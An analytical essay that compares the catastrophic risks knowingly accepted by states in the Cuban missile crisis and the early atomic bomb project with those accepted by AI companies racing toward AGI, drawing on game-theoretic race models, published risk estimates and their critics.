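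The two models differ on how much a single company can achieve by slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's baseline model, rivals do not react to a very small slowdown and react only partly to a large one. A chief executive who says "we can't slow down alone" is therefore making an empirical claim about how rivals would react, and that claim could be wrong.

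### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan works out in full the argument, mentioned earlier, that a catastrophe shared by leader and follower deters neither. Two players compete to deploy AGI first. Let W be the value of AGI if it is safe, p the chance that it causes a catastrophe, L the loss each player then suffers, K the cost of deploying, and s the share of W that goes to the player who comes second. The payoffs are:

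Moving first: (1 − p) × (1 − s) × W − p × L − K

Waiting while the rival moves: (1 − p) × s × W − p × L

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

(1 − p) × (1 − 2s) × W − K.

The term p × L appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when they are compared. If the winner takes everything (s = 0), W is 100, K is 10, p is 50% and L is 1,000, then moving first is worth −460 and waiting is worth −500. Moving first is better by 40, and the difference would be the same if L were a million. Tan calls the range of cases in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". With the other numbers unchanged, it covers every W between 20 and 1,020.

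The calculation compares going first only with going second, and not with a world in which nobody deploys, which would be worth 0 to both players. The result also fails if going first raises the risk. At a risk of 55% instead of 50%, going first is worth −515, so the player waits.

A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to race. If it estimates its own risk at 45% and the rival's at 50%, the advantage of going first grows from 40 to 95, and most of the increase comes from the prospect of preventing a catastrophe. The player therefore races harder when it expects a worse catastrophe. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning in statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. If two companies each believe they are the safer one, both speed up, even though at least one of them is mistaken.

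Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive if its rival also refrains, so the harm of nuclear war counts only against striking and deters it. In Tan's AI race, waiting offers no protection. This difference comes from the technology, so it doesn't show that AI companies will accept more risk than nuclear powers. A nuclear power that entered the same race would face the same calculation as a company.

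### Whether the models single out companies

Tan's players are countries. The December 2025 version was written to explain why the United States and China were speeding up their AI investment despite the danger, and the 2026 revision still calls the players "sovereign agents". An earlier model by Polborn (2025), who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, opens with the American and German atomic bomb projects of 1942. Gan and Bueno de Mesquita's group write about firms, but their reasoning would apply equally to governments that wanted a military advantage.

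Gan's formula could also support the opposite view, that states accept more risk. In one variation, Gan makes the prize larger, so that a loser keeps only a tenth of what the winner has. The companies then race as fast as the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. If military defeat is worse for a state than losing the market is for a company, the same mechanism would make states race harder.

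Companies might still accept more risk than states because there are more leading AI companies than rival superpowers. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous. But in Polborn's earlier model, additional players reduce recklessness, and only the most reckless player determines how much risk everyone takes. It is therefore unclear from theory alone whether five companies are more dangerous than two states.

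The idea that companies gamble with other people's lives also applies to states, but less strongly. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so an American government that cared only about its own citizens would ignore most of the people it put at risk. A company that cared only about its shareholders would ignore even more. Citizens can also vote a government out, while most people have no say in who runs an AI company. This is probably the best reason to think companies accept more risk than states, but none of these models measures this difference. Gan counts only the companies' own losses, and Tan only those of the two players.

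All the models also assume a large reward for coming first. In Tan's algebra, the reason to go first disappears if the second player gets half the value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racers may overestimate what they stand to win, and the research organisation RAND warns against overreacting to leads that turn out to be temporary. A company has less to gain from being first if its customers can easily switch to a later, better product, but it will still race if its managers overestimate the gain.

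Governments can also regulate companies, but no higher authority can regulate rival states. Tan proposes that regulators make a developer deposit money before deployment and keep it if the developer deploys without an independent safety certificate. Full deterrence would take a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, which Tan admits nobody could pay, but a smaller one would still help. Tan also suggests making winners share their gains. Companies may therefore accept more risk than states if they are unregulated, but less if they are regulated. Russell complains that governments have not used their power to regulate companies.

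The companies' conduct so far does not show how much they would risk for the market alone. Huamani reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are competing fiercely with each other and preparing to sell shares to the public, but also that both want to stay ahead of Chinese companies. In The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Amodei calls building AI too fast "reckless", but says that not building it could leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". If he means it, Anthropic accepts some of the risk out of the same fear of a foreign rival that is supposed to make states reckless.

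## The case that the kind of actor does not decide

An AI company that builds partly because it fears China is hard to classify as either a threatened state or a competing business. Some people think the classification matters little, because how much risk a leader accepts depends on how bad losing looks, how close the rival is and what the rival has just done. Others think the nuclear and AI records are too different to compare.

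### Circumstances instead of actors

Most of the race models described so far would work just as well if states and companies swapped places. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential one, calls its competitors "teams". Each team has some level of capability and chooses how careful to be. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's precautions set the chance of disaster, so a winner that takes 80% of the possible precautions has a 20% chance of causing one. Success is worth 1 to the winner, disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Teams therefore give up safety to come first, and they give up more the worse they expect losing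 to be.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team's precautions s depend on its lead Δ over the second team:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own precautions to just below s − Δ. Overtaking would then be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win would be worth s × (1 − e). Overtaking stops being attractive once s falls to Δ / e, so that is the most careful the leader can be without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

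The table applies the formula to four hypothetical contests. A lead of 1 equals the boost a team would get from dropping every precaution.

| Contest | Enmity | Lead | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that see defeat as ruin, nearly level | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 80% |
| Companies that could live with losing, nearly level | 0.25 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| Companies that expect a single permanent winner, nearly level | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 80% |
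| States that see defeat as ruin, one far ahead | 1 | 0.8 | 80% | 20% |

The companies that expect a permanent winner behave exactly like the threatened states, and the state that is far ahead behaves like a company under little competitive pressure. The second team's temptation to overtake limits how many precautions a leader can take, so the leader could also take more if it convinced its rival that losing would be bearable.

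A rival's latest move matters because it shows how close the race is. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities vary by as much as a team could gain from dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster is then 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. A leader who learns that the gap is wide can take more precautions, but on average the teams are more dangerous when they are better informed. In the 2026 race experiment, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, which also suggests that position matters.

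The effect of the number of competitors can be mistaken for an effect of the kind of actor. If no team knows anyone's capability, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60% chance of disaster, compared with 50% for two teams with an enmity of 1. Someone who saw five AI companies take more risk than two superpowers might blame the profit motive when the cause was the larger number of competitors.

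The two races also affect each other. The historian Niall Ferguson describes one "barely controlled" race between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he argues that if Washington and Beijing eased their rivalry, the top American companies would have less reason for "mafia-like behavior". If he is right, the same companies would take fewer risks when the rivalry between the two governments was weaker.

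### What institutions change

Two leaders who face the same stakes may act differently because different people can stop them. A board can dismiss a chief executive, and a court can order a company to stop selling a product. Military officers can also add risks that no leader chose, as one Soviet commander did in Cuba.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that companies race to cut safety when they can push the cost of accidents onto others, and that the race ends when regulation makes them bear it. Their main example is self-driving cars. Cruise was more aggressive than its competitor Waymo, had a worse safety record, and fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Ferguson points to the nuclear industry, where every American utility joined a common safety body, the Institute of Nuclear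 Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In June 2026 he found no comparable system for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to be under less pressure to cut safety, because the accidents would happen mostly at home. They note that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, and that a public backlash held the nuclear power industry back in many countries. This argument has limited force here because the essay excludes military AI and deals with accidents whose damage stays local, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten every country. The nuclear example could also support the view that circumstances decide how much risk is accepted, since it compares two technologies rather than states and companies.

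The claim that the kind of actor does not decide can never be wrong if every difference between a company and a state counts as a circumstance. Someone who holds that view could count courts and boards as circumstances too. The claim is worth testing only in a narrower form, in which the kind of actor makes no difference once the consequences of losing, the size of the gap and the rival's conduct are equal. The race models cannot test this, because they assume that all competitors make decisions in the same way.

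A race between states could carry more total risk than a race between companies, even if the states were no more willing to cut corners. *AI race*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a race between governments could make a war between great powers more likely than a race between private firms would.

### Whether the two records can be compared

Kennedy's odds became known through later accounts, and they concern a crisis that lasted days. The AI figures concern a technology that nobody has built yet, and people who quote them may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

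Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this objection most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, as a car insurer does, or with a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid strikes. They argue that extinction by AI has neither, so the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Forecasters with strong records in other fields gave a median estimate of 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave estimates close to zero. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

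A good record of forecasting other events would not show whose risk estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true odds of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. Someone could therefore predict elections very well and still overstate the chance of extinction a thousandfold without anyone being able to tell.

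*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) observes that the blogger Scott Alexander's odds of extinction by AI, between one in five and one in three, are higher than the odds bettors give Marco Rubio of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic of AI extinction risk since at least 2018, unintentionally illustrates how the two estimates differ, because bettors can learn from many past nominations and will find out in 2028 whether they were right, whereas Alexander has no such history to draw on.

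*AI as Normal Technology* adds that nuclear and AI risks involve different kinds of uncertainty. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the earth, it was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in this sense, because the true risk may be zero and research might show that it is. Nuclear war is not speculative, because observation could not establish in advance whether it will happen.

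The distinction is not clean, because some of Kennedy's uncertainty was also about facts that already existed, such as the nuclear torpedoes on the Soviet submarines. Both kinds of uncertainty also matter equally to someone who must decide today. They differ in what waiting can achieve. An AI executive could hold back until research had reduced the uncertainty, but would fall behind competitors, while Kennedy had only days. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the uncertainty, an executive who believes the danger may be real has less excuse for going ahead than Kennedy had.

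### Critics who call the warnings marketing

Some critics doubt that the danger exists. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the writer Cal Newport says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that many key innovations are missing. Narayanan has been more guarded. He wrote in September 2026 that AI companies were not close to superintelligence and that humans remained a useful bottleneck in research. But he thought that fully automated self-improvement could upset the balance between humans and AI, and that governments should consider regulating it.

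Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, rejects the warnings outright. In May 2026 he advised people to ignore AI chief executives because they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI doom a story that the industry has imposed. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) treats the extinction thesis mainly as an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of computing power, and holds that a financial bubble has inflated it.

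In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising. He jokes that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He considers the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

LeCun's criticisms have different implications for whether AI executives accept catastrophic risk. In an October 2026 interview reported by Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called Amodei "completely deluded" and described talk of extinction as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If an executive exaggerates the danger to raise money, he has not accepted the risk he describes. But if he is deluded, he has accepted it, because he believes in the danger and builds anyway, and this shows he is willing to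 gamble whether or not the danger is real.

The unreliability of the forecasts therefore matters less here than it does for public policy. A government that wants to restrict AI needs odds it can defend to citizens who disagree. How much risk an executive accepted depends on what the executive believed, however poor the reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy and allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. The psychologist Gary Marcus rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he credits Jacob Coxon with helping to show what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. A more serious problem for the comparison is whether the speakers meant what they said, which has to be judged from evidence about each one.

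### What rough figures can still rank

Uncertain numbers can still show which of two risks is larger. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) argues that probabilities for unique events are useful, even for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus. According to Axios, LeCun says that any figure for AI doom is a wild guess, yet he still ranks AI doom as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

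Two risk estimates can be ranked reliably only when the gap between them is larger than their likely errors. Arthur Compton's reported limit for the first atomic test, three chances in a million, would still be lower than an AI leader's 10% even if each number were wrong by a factor of 100. Kennedy's one in three and Amodei's 25% are far too close to rank. The nuclear figures are also less reliable than the contrast with AI suggests, since Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy disagreed widely about the odds of war. A comparison of Kennedy and Amodei has to rely more on what they believed and did than on the odds they gave.

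Five questions divide the people who hold these views:

1. How much nuclear risk did leaders knowingly accept? If most of them saw as little danger as Douglas Dillon did, the case that threatened states gamble more loses much of its historical support.
2. What do AI leaders mean by their odds of catastrophe? The case against the companies is much weaker if the figures are sales talk, or if they describe something milder than catastrophe.
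3. Does fear of losing make people take larger gambles? Those who expect threatened states to be the most reckless need the answer to be yes, and so do those who think circumstances decide.
4. Do AI companies see losing the market as fatal? If they do, they may behave like threatened states. If they don't and still run large risks, the likelier explanation is that most of the harm would fall on other people.
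5. How have governments and AI companies acted when safety would have cost them speed? Their conduct is evidence even for someone who distrusts every number.

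## How much nuclear risk leaders knowingly accepted

Most of the historical support for the belief that threatened states will risk catastrophe comes from the Cuban missile crisis. Neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a nuclear war over Cuba, yet each took steps he knew would make one more likely. How much risk they accepted depends on how great they thought the danger was at the time and what else they could have done.

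### A threat that leaves something to chance

A threat to start a nuclear war over missiles in Cuba was hard to believe, because the war would have devastated the country that started it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained that brinkmanship gets around this problem through what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader takes a step that could lead to war by accident or miscalculation, and the other side can remove the danger by giving way.

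In a passage that Dixit and colleagues quote, Schelling compared the two sides to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. On firm ground, neither can frighten the other by walking towards the edge, because neither would jump. But if there are loose pebbles and gusts of wind, a climber who goes near the edge may slip and pull the other over, so approaching it becomes a threat.

Suppose Kennedy rates the harm of leaving the missiles in place at 10 and the harm of nuclear war at 100, while Khrushchev rates the harm of withdrawing them at 5 and of war at 100. Kennedy would never choose war, but he would accept any risk of it below 10% if that were sure to get rid of the missiles. Khrushchev would withdraw them to avoid any risk above 5%. Kennedy would therefore accept a 7% risk, and Khrushchev would withdraw to avoid it. If Khrushchev instead rated withdrawal at 15, he would withdraw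 only to avoid a risk above 15%, which is more than Kennedy would accept. Neither leader knows how the other rates these outcomes, so each learns by raising the risk and watching what the other does.

The opponent must also believe that backing down will end the danger. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, still wanted to attack Cuba after Khrushchev backed down. Dixit and colleagues point out that the Soviets would have gained nothing by backing down if they had thought Kennedy could not control men like LeMay.

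### Blockade, alert and secret trade

On 16 October, the day he learned of the missiles, Kennedy told his advisers his main reason for acting. He said he should have announced a month earlier that the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba. But he had said it would not allow them, and if it now did nothing, "then I think our risks increase". Bernstein quotes this remark in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* and adds that Kennedy, his defence secretary Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy agreed that the missiles did not realistically increase the military threat. In a first salvo, the United States could have launched about 3,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 250.

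The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, disagreed and thought the missiles changed the balance substantially. But Kennedy was mostly concerned about Soviet pressure on Berlin and American credibility, and he also had congressional elections to think about. This matters for the comparison with AI because, in the best-known example of a leader risking nuclear war under military threat, the president did not believe he faced military defeat.

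For the first three days, Kennedy and his advisers seriously discussed only military attacks. On 18 October he went over a timetable for air strikes that weekend. He moved away from the idea after the CIA reported that some of the missiles might already work, so the Soviets could fire them during an attack. His civilian advisers also learned that the Joint Chiefs wanted a massive strike and would rather do nothing than attack the missile sites alone. On 20 October the advisers favoured a blockade by 11 votes to 6. Air strikes were still likely enough that Kennedy's staff also prepared a speech announcing that the air force had already bombed Cuba, according to Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

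The blockade was less dangerous than an air strike but more dangerous than a private approach to Moscow. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to the Soviet Union, recommended a private approach in a letter to Kennedy on 18 October, arguing that the United States could still take stronger action if talks failed. Bernstein finds no sign that any of Kennedy's main advisers pressed for this. Walton charges in *Cold War and Counterrevolution* (1972) that Kennedy "consciously risked nuclear catastrophe" without sufficient reason. Kennedy did have a reason for secrecy, since he feared that the Soviets would speed up their work if they knew he had found the missiles. But if quiet diplomacy had a fair chance of success, he could have avoided much of the risk of the following week.

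On 24 October, the day the blockade took effect, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2, one level below the alert for imminent nuclear war. The order went out over open communications, and Bernstein notes that the Soviets could have taken it as a sign that an American first strike was coming. The alert is a clear example of Schelling's method because it made the threat of war more believable by making a mistake more likely.

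Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's book about the outbreak of the First World War and told his advisers that he feared starting a chain of events that would lead to general war by accident, according to *The Two Faces of American Power* (2009). To limit the danger, he tried to make sure that nobody could fire the American missiles in Turkey and Italy without his express order. The Joint Chiefs protested that this showed a lack of confidence in standing orders. His officials also wanted the navy to let obviously civilian ships through and to form its blockade line closer to Cuba, to give the Soviets more time to reconsider. The navy let some ships pass but mostly followed its usual procedures.

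On Saturday 27 October, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the United States should strike back if it lost a plane. Kennedy held off, but the military was preparing an air strike for Monday or Tuesday. One participant told WGBH in an interview that accepting Khrushchev's demand would have meant publicly sacrificing an ally's security "because we had a gun at our heads".

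Kennedy privately accepted the demand. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the American missiles would leave Turkey within months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. The United States would also promise not to invade Cuba. The offer came with a deadline of 12 to 24 hours and a warning of "drastic consequences". On Sunday morning Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles. He had apparently decided to do so before Kennedy's letter reached him.

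The 15 missiles in Turkey were obsolete, and the United States already wanted to replace them with a submarine. The historian Michael Dobbs told WUSF's *On The Brink* that Kennedy did not think they were enough reason for nuclear war. When Kennedy asked how many Americans would die if a single Soviet missile got through, his military advisers said about half a million. He replied that the country had taken almost a century to recover from losing that many in the Civil War.

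### Where Kennedy's odds come from

*Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* traces the range "between one out of three and even" to *Kennedy*, a 1965 biography by Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter. According to Sorensen, Kennedy later said that during the crisis, the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him to be in this range. Kennedy was recalling his belief after he knew how the crisis had ended.

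Later accounts differ on who made the estimate and when. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, in Foreign Affairs, places it during the standoff, while the Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same range to historians judging "in hindsight". Both accounts probably go back to a single remark that Sorensen reported, though a reader who sees both might think historians had independently confirmed Kennedy's estimate.

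Dixit and colleagues, citing Dobbs, report a lower estimate from the time, when Kennedy thought there was a 20% chance of war on the day the blockade took effect. The two figures are compatible, because the most frightening events came after that day. The 20% figure better reflects the risk he accepted when he began the blockade, since he could not yet know how the week would go.

Both figures refer to war, which might have remained conventional. If Kennedy had thought that such a war had a 50% chance of becoming nuclear, his later odds would imply a 17% to 25% chance of nuclear war. He probably thought that chance of escalation was high. On 29 October he told two of the Joint Chiefs that everybody would use nuclear weapons "in extremis", and that even the smallest ones carried a great risk of things getting out of control.

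Other officials saw much less danger. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst in one of the government's working groups, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war at between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They reasoned that Khrushchev would have to back down because the United States had so many more nuclear weapons. Ellsberg was astonished by senior officials' higher estimates, but later decided that those officials had been right because they knew how much control they were losing. *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes his later view that the danger on 27 October alone was greater than the one in ten estimated by Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence.

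The highest of these estimates is 500 times the lowest, so we can learn little from them about how close the world came to war. They are more useful as evidence of how much risk each person accepted.

### A model of the thirteen days

To estimate how the danger grew during the Cuban missile crisis, Dixit and colleagues modelled it as a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Their game has 13 steps, one for each day from 16 to 28 October, and at each step both sides choose whether to concede or hold out.

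If one side concedes alone, it loses L and the other gains W. If neither concedes, there is a chance p of a catastrophe that costs a side C, and otherwise the game continues the next day. Let q be the chance that the opponent concedes today, and V the value of still being in the game tomorrow. A side's choices are then worth:

Concede: −(1 − q) × L

Hold out: q × W + (1 − q) × [(1 − p) × V − p × C]

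The paper sets W and L at 1 and lets C be anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. Each side knows its own C but not the other's. The sides that would suffer most from a catastrophe concede first, so those still in the game after a week are the ones that would suffer least. A side with a C below 1 never concedes, because it prefers catastrophe to conceding.

The table shows some of the results from the Dixit and colleagues paper's 2019 version.

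| October 1962 | Assumed chance of catastrophe if neither side concedes that day | Highest C at which a side holds out | Chance of catastrophe that day if the crisis gets that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th | 1% | 9.9 | 1% |
| 22nd | 10% | 4.3 | 7% |
| 24th | 20% | 2.9 | 13% |
| 26th | 50% | 1.8 | 30% |
| 27th | 75% | 1.4 | 46% |
| 28th | 100% | 1.2 | 71% |

The last column is lower than the second because one side may concede and end the danger. Dixit and colleagues stress that the daily risks are guesses, though the events of the crisis and Kennedy's own estimates guided them. They put the chance of catastrophe over the whole crisis at 58%.

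That total does not seem to follow from the rest of the table. Both sides hold out past 22 October only if each has a C below about 4.3. The chance of this is about 19%, so later days can add at most 19 percentage points to the total, which had already reached 19% by then according to the paper. Multiplying out the daily risks and thresholds gives a total of about 16%. For a crisis that has lasted until 24 October, the same calculation gives about 35% from that day on, which is close to the odds Kennedy later remembered.

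The paper's daily risks look too high. Neither side conceded before 28 October, and if the paper's figures were right, holding out that long would have left about a 4% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A more likely explanation than luck is that Kennedy's 20% referred to the rest of the crisis, whereas the model uses it as the risk for a single day.

We can also use the model to estimate how badly Khrushchev wanted to avoid backing down. On 22 October the Soviet leadership secretly decided not to let the crisis lead to war. If we count this as the day he conceded, his C was about 4.3, meaning he considered catastrophe only about four times as bad as backing down. By Powell's formula for resolve, such a leader would run a risk of up to 38% if surviving it guaranteed victory.

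Khrushchev is unlikely to have considered a nuclear war only four times as bad as a loss of prestige. Dixit and colleagues suggest instead that both sides underestimated the danger until the near-collisions of the last two days. A leader who sees a 5% risk will hold out longer than one who sees a 50% risk, even if both fear war equally. We therefore cannot determine from the model how much of the danger the two leaders knowingly accepted.

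### The missiles Kennedy let stay

Kennedy had much more time to consider the smaller nuclear weapons that the Soviets left in Cuba. They included Lunas, inaccurate battlefield rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead up to 40 kilometres. They could have destroyed an invading force, though they could not reach American cities. An American plane photographed a Luna launcher on 25 October, and Kennedy heard about it the next day.

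McNamara said many years later that "we never in the world believed he had tactical nuclear weapons". But *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* (Coleman, 2007) uses White House recordings and declassified documents to show that officials assumed the Lunas had nuclear warheads, though they had no proof. The admiral in charge of the invasion plan asked to take tactical nuclear weapons with his troops, to use if the Soviets used theirs first. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs let him take launchers that could fire nuclear warheads, but he needed further approval to take the warheads.

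On 7 November, Kennedy's advisers left the Lunas off the list of weapons that the Soviets had to remove. On 29 November, Kennedy explained why he accepted this. He expected that Khrushchev would probably keep the rockets and troops in Cuba unless the United States formally guaranteed not to invade. Kennedy thought such a guarantee would strengthen the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, and cause trouble at home. He said he would "much rather have all this stuff there" than be bound by a guarantee.

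Coleman concludes that the weapons were a known risk at the height of the crisis and an acceptable one during the settlement. Kennedy had given up missiles in Turkey in October to end a large and immediate danger, but in November he refused to accept political damage to remove a smaller one that would matter mainly if he ordered an invasion. He was still careful about new provocations. The Joint Chiefs repeatedly asked for low-level flights over Cuba to look for the Lunas, but Kennedy and most of his advisers rejected the flights as too risky.

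Khrushchev also became less willing to run the risk. At first he expected to hand the Lunas over to Cuba. In mid-November he learned that Castro had ordered his forces to shoot down American surveillance planes, and he decided to bring every nuclear warhead home. On 20 November he told Kennedy that they had all left Cuba, although the tactical warheads did not leave until December.

### Dangers that nobody had accepted

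Kennedy never knew about some of the nuclear weapons in Cuba. The Soviets had also sent 80 warheads for cruise missiles, some of them probably aimed at the American naval base at Guantánamo. American analysts counted the missiles but mistook them for a type that carried only conventional explosives.

A Soviet general caused alarm in 1992 when he seemed to say that Khrushchev had let the commander in Cuba decide for himself whether to fire tactical nuclear weapons at invaders. Coleman reports that historians have since corrected this. The commander had the technical means to fire but was under orders not to without Moscow's permission, and the warheads for the Luna rockets were apparently more than 450 kilometres from their launchers. Foreign Affairs is right that he could have launched without codes from Moscow, but it overstates how ready the weapons were. It is unclear whether he would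 have followed his orders during an invasion.

Many of the worst moments came from the military alerts themselves. Bernstein draws on research by Dobbs and the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents involving nuclear weapons. During the crisis, the United States test-fired a long-range missile from California, which Soviet agents could have mistaken for the start of an attack. On 27 October, the northern lights blinded the pilot of another U-2 on a routine flight to the North Pole, and he strayed over the Soviet Union. The air force sent up fighters armed with nuclear weapons to help him. Neither Kennedy nor any of his top advisers controlled these events.

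Alerts make such accidents more likely because forces move more weapons, tired and frightened people are in charge of them, and each side is watching the other for signs of attack. Bernstein considers serious mistakes "virtually inevitable" under these conditions, and criticises Kennedy's advisers for planning as though they could manage everything.

The best-known near miss, in which a Soviet submarine almost fired a nuclear torpedo, shows how much could depend on chance. In the usual account, three officers had to agree to fire, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Dixit and colleagues describe a more recent version in which the submarine had surfaced at night and American planes dropped flares to take photographs. The captain thought he was under attack and ordered his crew to dive and prepare the torpedo. A signals officer had got stuck in the tower with his searchlight, which kept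 Arkhipov outside long enough to see an American destroyer signal an apology and tell the captain in time.

Hellman suggests a 25% chance that the submarine would have used the torpedo, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to. This is little more than a guess, but even a much lower figure would exceed the 1% that Bundy gave for war from all causes.

Kennedy feared an accidental war, which suggests that his odds included some allowance for events like these, but he could not know whether that allowance was large enough.

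In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might act alone and send troops to the Middle East. Henry Kissinger and other senior American officials met without President Nixon and raised American forces around the world to DEFCON 3. The Soviets did not send troops, Washington pressed Israel to respect the ceasefire, and the alert ended within days. The officials deliberately used the danger of war, as Kennedy had in the Cuban missile crisis, but at a lower level of alert and for a shorter time.

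In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet officials feared it could be cover for a real attack, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft on higher alert. An American intelligence officer in Europe noticed the activity and advised against putting Western forces on alert in response. Historians still disagree about how serious the danger was. Western leaders learned of the Soviet fears only afterwards, so the exercise doesn't show how much risk they were willing to accept.

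### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Scientists on the American atomic bomb project faced a much larger possible catastrophe while they feared that Germany might get the bomb first. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released enough energy, it would heat the surrounding air and spread around the world.

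Another physicist on the project, Hans Bethe, soon concluded that this would not happen, because the heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the full calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. They made assumptions that exaggerated how easily nitrogen would fuse, and still found that the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The losses were always at least about 1.6 times the gains, and the margin was that narrow only at temperatures far above any that the bombs then under consideration could produce.

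The limit of three chances in a million attributed to Arthur Compton comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been higher than that, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe later rejected the story and thought Buck had misunderstood. The physicists' calculation compares two flows of energy and does not produce a probability, so a figure such as three in a million could at most be someone's estimate of the chance that they had made a mistake.

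Compton's limit is therefore not a measured threshold that we can compare with Kennedy's 20%. The scientists could also reduce the danger by analyzing it further, whereas the danger Kennedy faced depended on the actions of frightened people in two countries. Still, the scientists checked whether the bomb could destroy the world before they tested it, even though they had a strong military reason to hurry.

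### What the two leaders paid

Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions to end the crisis. Khrushchev's did him more public damage. He withdrew the missiles without consulting Castro, and when his colleagues dismissed him two years later, the Cuban adventure was one of their main charges against him. Kennedy's concession stayed secret for about 25 years, and only about half of his top advisers knew of it at the time. Secrecy limited the political damage, and a leader who can hide a concession may be willing to make one even when less afraid.

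The crisis therefore suggests that a leader knowingly accepted a substantial risk of war but limited it, which is a narrower claim than people often draw from it. He began a confrontation that he thought had about a 20% chance of leading to war, even though he did not expect military defeat. But he ran that risk for only days, chose the milder military options and accepted his opponent's main demand when the danger rose. The two leaders would have had no reason to make a deal if they had been willing to run any risk to win.

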